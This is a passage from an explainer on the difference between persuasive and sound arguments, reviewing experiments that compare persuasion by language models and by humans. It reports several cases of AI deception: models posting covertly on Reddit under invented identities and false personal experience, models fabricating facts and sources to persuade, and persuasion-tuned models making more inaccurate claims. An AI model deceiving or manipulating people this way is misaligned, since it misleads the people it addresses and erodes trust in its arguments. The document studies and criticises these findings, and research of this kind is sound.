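# Persuasiveness and soundness in arguments written by language models

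## What is the difference between a persuasive argument and a sound one?

An argument is persuasive to the extent that it changes its audience's beliefs. It is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, so an argument can be persuasive without being sound. Logicians and rhetoricians have studied both properties since ancient Greece. The difference matters more in practice now that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a fluent case for almost any claim in seconds. Since about 2023, researchers have run experiments on how far such text changes readers' minds. Scholars also use the models to help with research, some of it in fields where nobody can check a conclusion by experiment or proof.

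### Validity, soundness and cogency

A premise is a statement that someone offers as a reason, and the conclusion is the statement that the premises are meant to support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have a false premise, as in "All fish can fly; a trout is a fish; so a trout can fly." A sound argument is valid and has only true premises, so its conclusion must be true. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, despite a false premise or an invalid form.

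None of these definitions mentions a reader, but persuasiveness depends on one, since the same page may convince a schoolchild and not an astronomer. An argument can therefore be persuasive, sound, both or neither, as in these four invented arguments about the cause of the seasons, which is the tilt of the Earth's axis. The last column is a guess about an ordinary adult reader.

| Argument | Sound? | Persuasive? |
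|---|---|---|
| If distance from the Sun caused the seasons, the whole Earth would have summer in the same months. Australia has summer while Canada has winter. So distance from the Sun does not cause the seasons. | Yes | Yes |
| Distance from the Sun does not cause the seasons. So distance from the Sun does not cause the seasons. | Yes | No |
| The closer you stand to a fire, the warmer you get. The Earth is closer to the Sun in some months than in others. So summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. | No | Yes |
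| People spend more time outdoors in summer. Human bodies give off heat. So crowds of people outdoors cause the summer. | No | No |

Both premises of the fire argument are true, and everyone knows the one about fires from experience. But the conclusion is false, because the Earth is nearest to the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. The argument also needs the premise that distance has more effect than anything else on how much a place warms up, and a reader who agrees with each step will probably not notice that this premise is missing.

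A circular argument with true premises is sound, yet it gives nobody who doubts the conclusion a reason to accept it. Soundness is therefore not enough to make an argument good, and most good arguments are not sound. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) observe in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* that most arguments in ordinary language are defeasible, which means that new information can overturn the conclusion even if every premise stands. Such arguments are usually judged by their cogency. A cogent argument has premises that are acceptable (rationally worthy of belief), relevant (they count for or against the conclusion) and sufficient (together they make it rational to draw the conclusion). The premises need to be acceptable rather than true because the truth is often unclear.

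Suppose a friend tells you that the bakery closes on Mondays. If her reason is that she found it shut on each of the last ten Mondays, the argument is cogent, though its conclusion could still be false if, for example, the closures were due to a long illness in the baker's family. If she found it shut only once, her premise is acceptable and relevant but not sufficient. If her reason is that the baker is left-handed, the premise is irrelevant, and if she learned of the closures from a fortune-teller, the premise is not acceptable. How many Mondays are enough is a matter of judgement, so two careful people can disagree about whether an argument is cogent, though they should not disagree about whether it is valid.

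### Scoring arguments

Wachsmuth and colleagues, a group of computational linguists, built a common scheme for rating arguments by sorting existing theories into three kinds of quality: cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. Cogency is logical quality. Effectiveness is rhetorical quality. Argumentation is effective if it persuades its target audience, and credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, a fitting style and good arrangement all contribute to this. Reasonableness concerns whether the argumentation helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept, and it includes an adequate reply to the objections one could expect. With the sub-dimensions and a score for overall quality, the scheme has 15 dimensions. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that researchers adopt this scheme most often.

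Three annotators then scored 320 short texts from online debate portals on every dimension, from 1 to 3. Cogency and effectiveness were closely correlated, at 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. This is only weak evidence that the distinction hardly matters in practice. The annotators estimated effectiveness by reading the texts, and nobody measured whether any audience changed its mind. The same person also gave both scores to the same text, so a good general impression could have raised both. The scores were not very reliable either, since all three annotators agreed on the cogency of only 40% of the texts. The writers were amateurs, and three-quarters of them got the lowest score for answering objections, so the collection probably included few skilled writers arguing a bad case.

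Language models may be such writers. *AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) compared human replies to 13,498 posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, with replies by three models that are old by 2026 standards (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B). Automatic classifiers, trained on existing collections of arguments with quality labels, scored the models' replies higher on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.18 for cogency and 0.24 for effectiveness. The classifiers judge only the text and don't check whether its premises are true, so the higher scores show that the models' replies have the form of a textbook argument, not that they are sound.

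### Do better-reasoned arguments persuade more?

The best evidence on this point predates language models. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, used meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) to pool experiments in which people read one of two versions of a message that differed in one feature. O'Keefe's 2002 paper, *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, found that persuaders lose nothing by arguing as textbooks say they should. Messages that stated their overall conclusion persuaded slightly more than messages that left it unsaid, with a correlation of about 0.10 across 17 studies, where 0 would mean that the two versions persuaded equally well. The correlation was 0.07 for naming the sources of one's information and 0.14 for laying out the supporting argument more completely. Across 42 studies, messages that raised and refuted opposing arguments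 persuaded more than messages that ignored them, with a correlation of 0.08, whereas raising objections without refuting them slightly reduced persuasion.

Stating the conclusion plainly, citing sources and answering objections are all good habits, and a fraudster can use every one of them to argue for something false. O'Keefe's results show that honest arguers can be explicit without becoming less persuasive, but they leave open whether readers can tell a sound argument from an unsound one that is presented equally well.

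Experiments that compare "strong" arguments with "weak" ones address the question more directly. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that a persuader might face, from humour to speaking rate. Strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones, with a correlation of 0.19. This is above the median of about 0.10 for all 30 choices, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in readers' responses (0.19 squared). The effect also varies across studies. A new study should be expected to find a correlation between −0.08 and 0.44, so weak arguments will be more persuasive in some settings.

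Even the 0.19 probably overstates how much readers respond to sound reasoning. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* points out that researchers often call arguments "strong" because they evoked mostly favourable thoughts in a test group, not because they met an independent standard. Such experiments therefore show, in part, that people are persuaded by arguments that people like. Some of the weak arguments merely promised a less attractive benefit, which is not a flaw in reasoning.

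One encouraging pattern in this literature is that the advantage of better arguments grows when readers think harder about the message, for instance because the topic affects them personally. Paying attention therefore helps, at least when it lets readers detect the difference in quality.

Sometimes an argument persuades through its wording rather than its premises. In *Normatively Responsible Advocacy*, O'Keefe (2006) gives the example of an operation that people judge more favourably when they hear it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions give the same information. He also describes an advocate whose audience already overestimates the danger of smoking. Correcting the error may make her less persuasive, and she would not be lying if she kept quiet.

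### How researchers measure persuasion

In the experiments on language models, participants typically rate their agreement with a statement, such as "The town should close its centre to cars", on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns them at random to groups. One group reads an argument for the statement or discusses it with a chatbot, while a control group reads nothing or something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a difference at the end must come from the argument or from chance.

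In an invented example, both groups start at an average rating of 40, and the readers end at 52 while the control group ends at 43. The readers moved 12 points, but the control group moved 3 without reading an argument, perhaps because people reconsidered a question they had just answered. The persuasive effect is the difference, 9 percentage points. This is an average movement along the scale and does not mean that 9% of the readers changed sides. Some experimenters skip the initial rating and compare only the final ratings, which also works if the groups are large.

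This number is a different kind of measure from O'Keefe's correlations, which come from comparing two versions of a message. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that a small difference between two versions does not make either ineffective, since both may have changed readers' views substantially.

An argument's persuasive effect does not show whether the argument is sound. A 9-point shift towards a true statement looks the same in the data as a 9-point shift towards a false one. To use persuasion as evidence of truth, researchers must know independently which claims are true and compare how often true and false claims persuade, a comparison expressed as a likelihood ratio. The average effect also does not show how the shift was distributed, since every reader may have moved by 9 points, or one in ten by 90 while the rest did not move. Nor does it show why readers moved. They may have followed the reasoning,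 trusted the tone or wanted to please the experimenter.

Experiments that measure persuasion only once, right after the reading, also cannot show whether the effect later fades or grows. Kumkale and Albarracín, in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled studies of messages that came with a reason for distrust, such as a source with poor credibility. Under some conditions, including when the message had strong arguments, recipients were more persuaded some time later than they had been at first.

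### Language models, alignment research and conceptual questions

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is after any stretch of text. It writes by repeatedly picking a next piece and adding it to the text. Engineers first adjust the model on an enormous body of text until it predicts well, then train it further in a stage called post-training. In one common form of post-training, the model produces several answers to the same request, people or an automated rater mark the better ones, and the engineers adjust the model to make similar answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, developers can reward correct answers directly because a machine can check them. Elsewhere they have to rely on ratings instead, and raters can only reward answers that convince them. Post-training on ratings therefore favours persuasive answers,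 and it favours sound ones only as far as the raters can tell the difference. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, warn that a better model can even have worse judgement if its developers train it more aggressively to appease its users.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Part of it is experimental. For example, researchers can give a model a task and count how often it cheats. Other parts are closer to philosophy, such as asking what it means for a system to do what its makers intend in a case they had not thought about, or whether good behaviour under test is a reason to expect good behaviour from a much more capable system. Several researchers have proposed using AI to work on AI safety, and a model that works on questions like these will answer with arguments.

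Cooper and colleagues call a question "conceptual" if it has no ground truth that anyone can realistically access and no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Most philosophical questions are conceptual, such as whether humans have free will. Whether the Riemann conjecture is true is not a conceptual question, because a proof would settle it, and neither is whether some compound causes cancer. Many subjects include both kinds of question. For example, mathematics can settle whether a given set of requirements for a voting system is contradictory, but which requirements a voting system ought to meet is a conceptual question.

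They argue that people can make progress on a question nobody can settle because arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, particularly in the context of what others have already argued. For example, nobody can say with authority whether utilitarianism, roughly the view that one should do whatever produces the most good overall, is the right moral theory. But suppose Alice defends it only for cases where the total good is finite, and Bob objects that it breaks down when the total is infinite. Whatever one thinks of utilitarianism, Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant to what Alice wrote.

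Philosophers have long disputed whether one can derive a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. One of the paper's examples attempts this with a valid argument. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critic might reply that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". The premise only reports what she believes, though, and the paper's expert raters gave this plausible-sounding reply almost no credit. A better reply attacks the premise that all her beliefs are true. Accepting that premise means accepting, among other things, that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do, which is already a moral claim. The two replies are about equally confident in tone, and a reader can tell which is better only by working through the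 logic.

Once models write research arguments, reviewers will judge text from systems that were rewarded for approval during training, on questions where readers' approval may be the only test. If a reviewer assumes an argument is sound because it convinced her, there will be no experiment to correct her.

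## Do arguments written by language models change minds as much as human ones?

In experiments between 2022 and early 2025, arguments by language models changed people's views about as much as human arguments did. Few of the humans were skilled persuaders, and the models were weak by the standards of 2026. In a much larger test that began in October 2025, newer models changed people's views more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The experiments had different set-ups, and comparing them gives a fair idea of where the models' advantage comes from.

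### Short written messages

The first experiments, in November and December 2022, involved 4,829 Americans. For *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, write 50 messages of about 200 words in favour of banning smoking in public places. They collected another 50 from laypeople, offering $100 for the most persuasive. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-3's messages raised support for the ban by 3.6 points compared with a control group, and the laypeople's raised it by 3.4. In a second experiment, on a ban on assault weapons, GPT-3's messages raised support by 1.8 points and the laypeople's by 2.4. Chance could easily explain both differences between model and human.

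In the second experiment, about 94% of readers of the model's messages believed a human had written them. Even so, readers rated the author of a model's message as better informed, more logical and less angry, and the author of a human message as more original and more inclined to tell stories.

Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* reports that the models' messages worked best on people who already supported the policy. Part of the average effect is therefore supporters becoming a little firmer in their views, rather than people changing their minds.

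Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, compared its own models with human writers in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024). The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as the regulation of emotional AI companions. For each of 56 claims, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author, and the models wrote arguments of the same length. The study had 3,832 participants, and readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. The human arguments moved readers most, but Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, came so close that the difference could be chance. Within each class of models, each generation was more persuasive than the last.

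The models worked from four prompts. One asked for logical reasoning, one for a mix of rhetorical techniques, and one for a case that would win over a sceptic. The fourth allowed the model to invent facts, statistics and sources, and it produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Durmus and colleagues suggest that people may accept what they read without checking it. Evidence, even when wrong, also persuaded readers more than emotional language did. Readers of a 250-word text who have no reason to look anything up may well respond to the appearance of evidence, which a model can supply even when the evidence doesn't exist.

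This experiment had a weak control. Its only comparison texts tried to refute indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and they changed almost nobody's rating. This shows that readers did not simply raise their rating after reading any text. But on a vague and unfamiliar topic, readers may still raise their rating slightly to look open-minded, and most participants changed theirs by one point or not at all.

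### GPT-4 in debates, against consultants and on Reddit

Because readers can't reply to a static message, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, held 600 live written debates with 900 participants. A computer assigned each participant a topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and a side to defend. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. Each debate lasted about ten minutes, with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half of the debates, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

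GPT-4 was the most persuasive opponent when it had the personal facts. The odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's view were then 81% higher than in debates between two humans, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 26% to 161%. Salvi and colleagues calculate that this made GPT-4 more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without the personal facts, the odds were 22% higher than with a human opponent, but the interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher, so GPT-4 may have had no advantage. Human opponents did no better when they had the same facts.

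The original paper also claimed that GPT-4 with personal facts beat GPT-4 without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. In the corrected analysis, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. GPT-4's lead over human opponents stands, but it is still unclear whether that lead came from the personal facts or from a general skill at arguing.

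In every condition except GPT-4 with personal facts, participants tended to end up more attached to the side they had been told to defend. People seem to persuade themselves while arguing, so part of GPT-4's success was that its opponents did not become more attached to their side. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it wrote less than the human debaters did, and the amount of text does not explain its success.

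*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with professional political consultants, whereas Bai's and Anthropic's human writers were not experts. The study showed 4,955 Americans one message on each of three issues: vaccine mandates, deportations, and whether elections in the United States are rigged. GPT-4's messages were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.0 points out of 100 when arguing for a statement and by 2.4 when arguing against it. Telling GPT-4 to write like a Democrat or a Republican did not reliably make its messages more persuasive.

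The lead was uneven, however. GPT-4 did better than the consultants when it argued that elections are rigged (by 4.1 points), that vaccine mandates are a bad response to a pandemic (6.3) and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration (3.4). On the opposite side of each issue there was no clear difference. All three positions are associated with the American right, and poor writing for the right by the consultants could explain the pattern as easily as good writing for it by GPT-4. The team also did not preregister this comparison, so it deserves less weight than the planned ones.

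All of these people knew they were taking part in research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested models on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the procedure. For each post, a model wrote 16 possible replies, a second model chose the best of them in a tournament, and one of 33 accounts posted the winner after a random delay. In one condition, other models guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to that person. The users had not consented to any of this. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit's chief legal officer condemned it, and the draft paper stopped circulating.

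The accounts posted 1,532 comments. Forum users award a "delta" to comments that change their minds, and each account reportedly received 6 to 12 deltas. The models therefore changed some minds, but judging whether they changed more than people would have requires the success rate of human commenters on the same threads. The experiment does show that fluent, targeted replies could pass for human contributions in a forum whose members enjoy arguing.

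Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis found that the accounts claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history, in 43% of the comments and appealed to first-hand experience in 65%. These claims were false, because a program has no profession or first-hand experience, and readers had no way to find out. Three-quarters of the comments cited outside sources such as laws or reports, whereas earlier research on the forum found no claim to authority in most human replies. The percentages are approximate, because another language model labelled the comments and people checked only samples of its work. The accounts made things up, and in Anthropic's experiment Claude was also most persuasive when it was free to do so.

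### Why the pooled result was a tie

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons, with 17,422 participants, from seven studies that directly compared models with humans, including those by Bai and colleagues and Salvi and colleagues. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This difference is practically zero, as researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect.

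Although the average difference between models and humans was zero, the results suggest that models are more persuasive in some settings and humans in others. About three-quarters of the variation between the results was beyond what sampling error would produce.

Three features of the pooled studies help explain why later experiments had different results. The search ended on 22 May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. In seven of the 12, participants read a single fixed message of no more than 500 words, so the model could not reply to objections. Developers had also probably not tuned the models for persuasion. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* notes this last limitation in its own tests and adds that a 200-word text may be too short to reveal a larger model's full ability.

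When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and subject together in their meta-analysis, conversations were more persuasive than single messages by about half a standard deviation. But the analysis estimated six quantities from 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may have fitted noise. It also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The claim that conversation is more persuasive therefore has to rest on newer experiments.

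### Champion debaters against newer models

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to give the human side the best possible chance of winning. They work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

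In the first three experiments, each participant discussed one of ten statements about British policy with a persuader in a text chat, typically for 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was human. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The persuading models ranged from ChatGPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were told to persuade by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier experiment with 19 models and 707 issues.

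The human persuaders came from four groups. The 132 random laypeople came from an online panel. The 87 selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament held to select them. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten statements by vote, had three weeks' notice, and were each paid for about eight hours of research. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

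The effects below are in percentage points, and the last column gives the models' lead over each group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

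The models moved people by about 13 points. Skill and preparation clearly helped the humans, since the debaters had almost twice the effect of the random laypeople, but the debaters still fell well short of the models. Even the best individual human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, about 4 below the models. Among participants who began by opposing the statement, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of humans.

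Over two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 of the debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations. After coaching, their messages were 19% longer and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The table somewhat understates how far the gap closed, because the 4.6 for uncoached debaters compares them with the models' average over three experiments. Measured within each experiment, the models' lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

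Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the AI down instead. In the first experiment, a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while a model's reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the new condition, the models had to answer at the debaters' pace, with messages that averaged 55 words. They no longer had a lead over the coached debaters (the difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Unconstrained models tested at the same time beat the slowed models by 4.2 points.

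When held to human length and speed, the models tied with the best humans in the study, which is still notable because those opponents were champions with coaching. Most of the models' advantage over expert humans therefore depends on how much they can write in a few minutes, at least in a live chat.

### More claims, whether true or not

Hackenburg and colleagues favour claim density as the explanation. Unconstrained models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed models about 12. Across 13 conditions, some human and some AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how much each condition changed people's views. When a model had to be brief, participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. The pattern agrees with O'Keefe's older finding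 that messages with a fuller supporting argument persuade slightly more.

The claims didn't need to be true. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75% of the differences, less than the number of claims of any kind. Some of that drop may be measurement error, because an automated system extracted the claims and checked them against web searches, and judging whether a claim is true is harder than counting it. But participants' own ratings point the same way. After the conversation, they rated how far they felt the other side had "lied or made things up", and this rating had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of only 0.05. The feeling of having learned a lot was also linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

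Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, and participants evidently could not tell which kind of model they were talking to.

Claim density probably doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Nobody varied the number of claims alone, and the slowed models differed from the others in both length and speed. Judging from the size of their improvement, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with the slowed models, which made 12. GPT-4 also matched human opponents in the debates of Salvi and colleagues while writing less. It is also unclear why more claims would persuade. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that a given person cares about. People may also take the number of points as a sign of a strong case, which is the most worrying possibility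 for anyone reading a model's long argument with many claims.

### Donations, and what remained after months

People can move a slider on a survey without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a text chat with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude an extra 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. The sum was small, though, and participants had only just received it. The canvassers also had to type, although they usually persuade people by speaking.

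In September 2026 the team invited everyone back. About two-thirds of the participants in the first three experiments, 2,782 people, rated the same statements again, typically ten months after their conversation. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude's effect nor the canvassers' was still detectable.

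The team had not registered this follow-up in advance, unlike the main experiments. Still, the small effect that remained after ten months suggests that participants had not only been telling the experimenters what they seemed to want to hear. The models kept 14% of their effect and the humans 5%, although one might have expected the models' effect to fade faster. Long, rapid messages leave less time to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last.

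Nobody knows whether the persuasive effects of repeated conversations would add up. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that a model's lead over paid human persuaders in a quiz faded as the interactions went on, which is some reason to doubt that the lead from a first conversation accumulates.

### Who took part and what they read

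The participants in all these studies were paid volunteers, mostly from online panels in the United States and Britain, except for the users of ChangeMyView, who did not know they were in an experiment. The volunteers faced no consequences for being wrong, and nobody asked them to check a claim or defend their final rating. Almost all the topics were political. Participants read a few hundred words or chatted for a quarter of an hour, whereas someone reviewing a research argument may spend days on it and can look up its sources. In the 2026 experiments, the models' lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points), and even the more knowledgeable participants were members of the public, not specialists.

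In the 2026 experiments, the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing until the other person had replied. These rules kept AI-written text out of their messages but also removed most of the benefit of preparation. People writing an essay or a research paper can take as much time as they need, so a model's speed is a much smaller advantage there. The closest comparisons to that situation are the older ones with written messages of similar length, and in the experiments of Bai and Anthropic the models roughly tied with lay writers. No published comparison in this group compares a 2026 model with an expert who has had weeks to write.

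The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a friend or a doctor may be much harder for a model to beat. They add that labels disclosing AI authorship have not been found to weaken a message's effect.

None of the experiments used philosophical arguments or arguments from alignment research. Anthropic's came closest by including ethical guidelines for space exploration among its topics, but the arguments were 250 words long and the readers had no training in ethics.

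## Does it matter to readers whether what the model argues is true?

Most of the experiments described so far were about political opinions, which can't be marked right or wrong. To study whether truth matters, some researchers check the factual claims a model makes in support of an opinion. Others have a model argue for the right or the wrong answer to a question with a known answer, and compare how often it persuades readers in each case. Models that say false things lose surprisingly little persuasiveness in both kinds of experiment, although truth helps under some conditions when the question has a known answer.

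### More persuasive and less accurate

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The study covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A version of GPT-4o that could search the web then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims by the models from 0 to 100. On a sample of the claims, its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

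The study found that conversation persuades more than a single message, which the earlier meta-analysis could not establish. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by about 9. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers mainly studied what makes a model persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant made it only 0.4 points more persuasive, while a model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training and instructions had the largest effects, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51% and 27% respectively.

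The researchers compared eight strategies for instructing the model. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences, both have a good reputation among campaigners but did worse than the simple instruction.

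For the post-training, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's views. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the participant saw the one predicted to shift them most. This raised the effect of two open Llama models from 7.3 points to about 9.6. It made a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that their developers had already trained heavily gained only 0.6 points.

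Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of 12 or more replies (Llama) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on 9,000 persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
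| Instruction to use made-up information (Llama) | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The second row gives the average persuasive effect across all models, but the fall in accuracy is only for the two most persuasive ones, the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. When the newer GPT-4o had to focus on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that the checker rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%, and the number of claims it made per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25. A model that has to make that many claims in a few minutes will probably include more weakly supported ones.

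Across the whole study, 81% of claims were accurate, but accuracy depended heavily on the model and on how strongly it was pushed to persuade. Newer models were not reliably more accurate. In one of the three experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, while the share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a model would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. That is almost seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

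The falsehoods themselves probably don't cause the extra persuasion, and are more likely a by-product of making more claims. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. The last row of the table is a more direct test, and there telling the model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's experiment, in which the freedom to invent facts produced the most persuasive arguments. But Anthropic compared invention with logical reasoning and rhetoric, whereas here the comparison was with a model that was already filling its replies with information. The instruction to fabricate also raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too little to show how persuasive a model would be if it lied much more.

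### The optimists' case

Some of these results suggest that people listen to evidence. The instruction to give facts and evidence was the most effective. According to theories of politically motivated reasoning, it should have been among the least effective, because people resist facts that threaten their group's views and are more easily persuaded by appeals to identity and emotion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues connect this result with earlier experiments on persuasion between humans, in which new information shifted people's political attitudes in the direction it supported, largely regardless of their prior beliefs.

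Conspiracy theories are a harder test because their believers have a reputation for dismissing all contrary evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 talk with people about such theories. According to Liu and colleagues, the conversations durably reduced belief in a wide range of theories, from faked moon landings to vaccine plots.

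If facts persuade, and a true position has more facts in its favour, honest persuaders should win on average. A related argument is that someone who defends a false position in a discussion is more likely to contradict themselves or rely on faulty reasoning, and that listeners can notice this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) trace this argument to the philosopher John Stuart Mill and, more recently, to Hugo Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday*.

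Even if facts persuade readers, it doesn't follow that true claims do. Anthropic's experiment suggested that readers may respond to the mere appearance of evidence. A true position has more real facts in its favour, but this gives it no advantage over a persuader who can invent as many as needed.

The conspiracy experiments don't show whether truth matters to readers, because the model argued for the accurate side. Liu and colleagues point out that most research on persuasion by AI has this limitation. If a model argues only for the truth, nobody can tell whether equally specific and confident falsehoods would have persuaded people just as well. There is some evidence that they would. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues, in which deceptive explanations by language models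 changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

### Right and wrong answers

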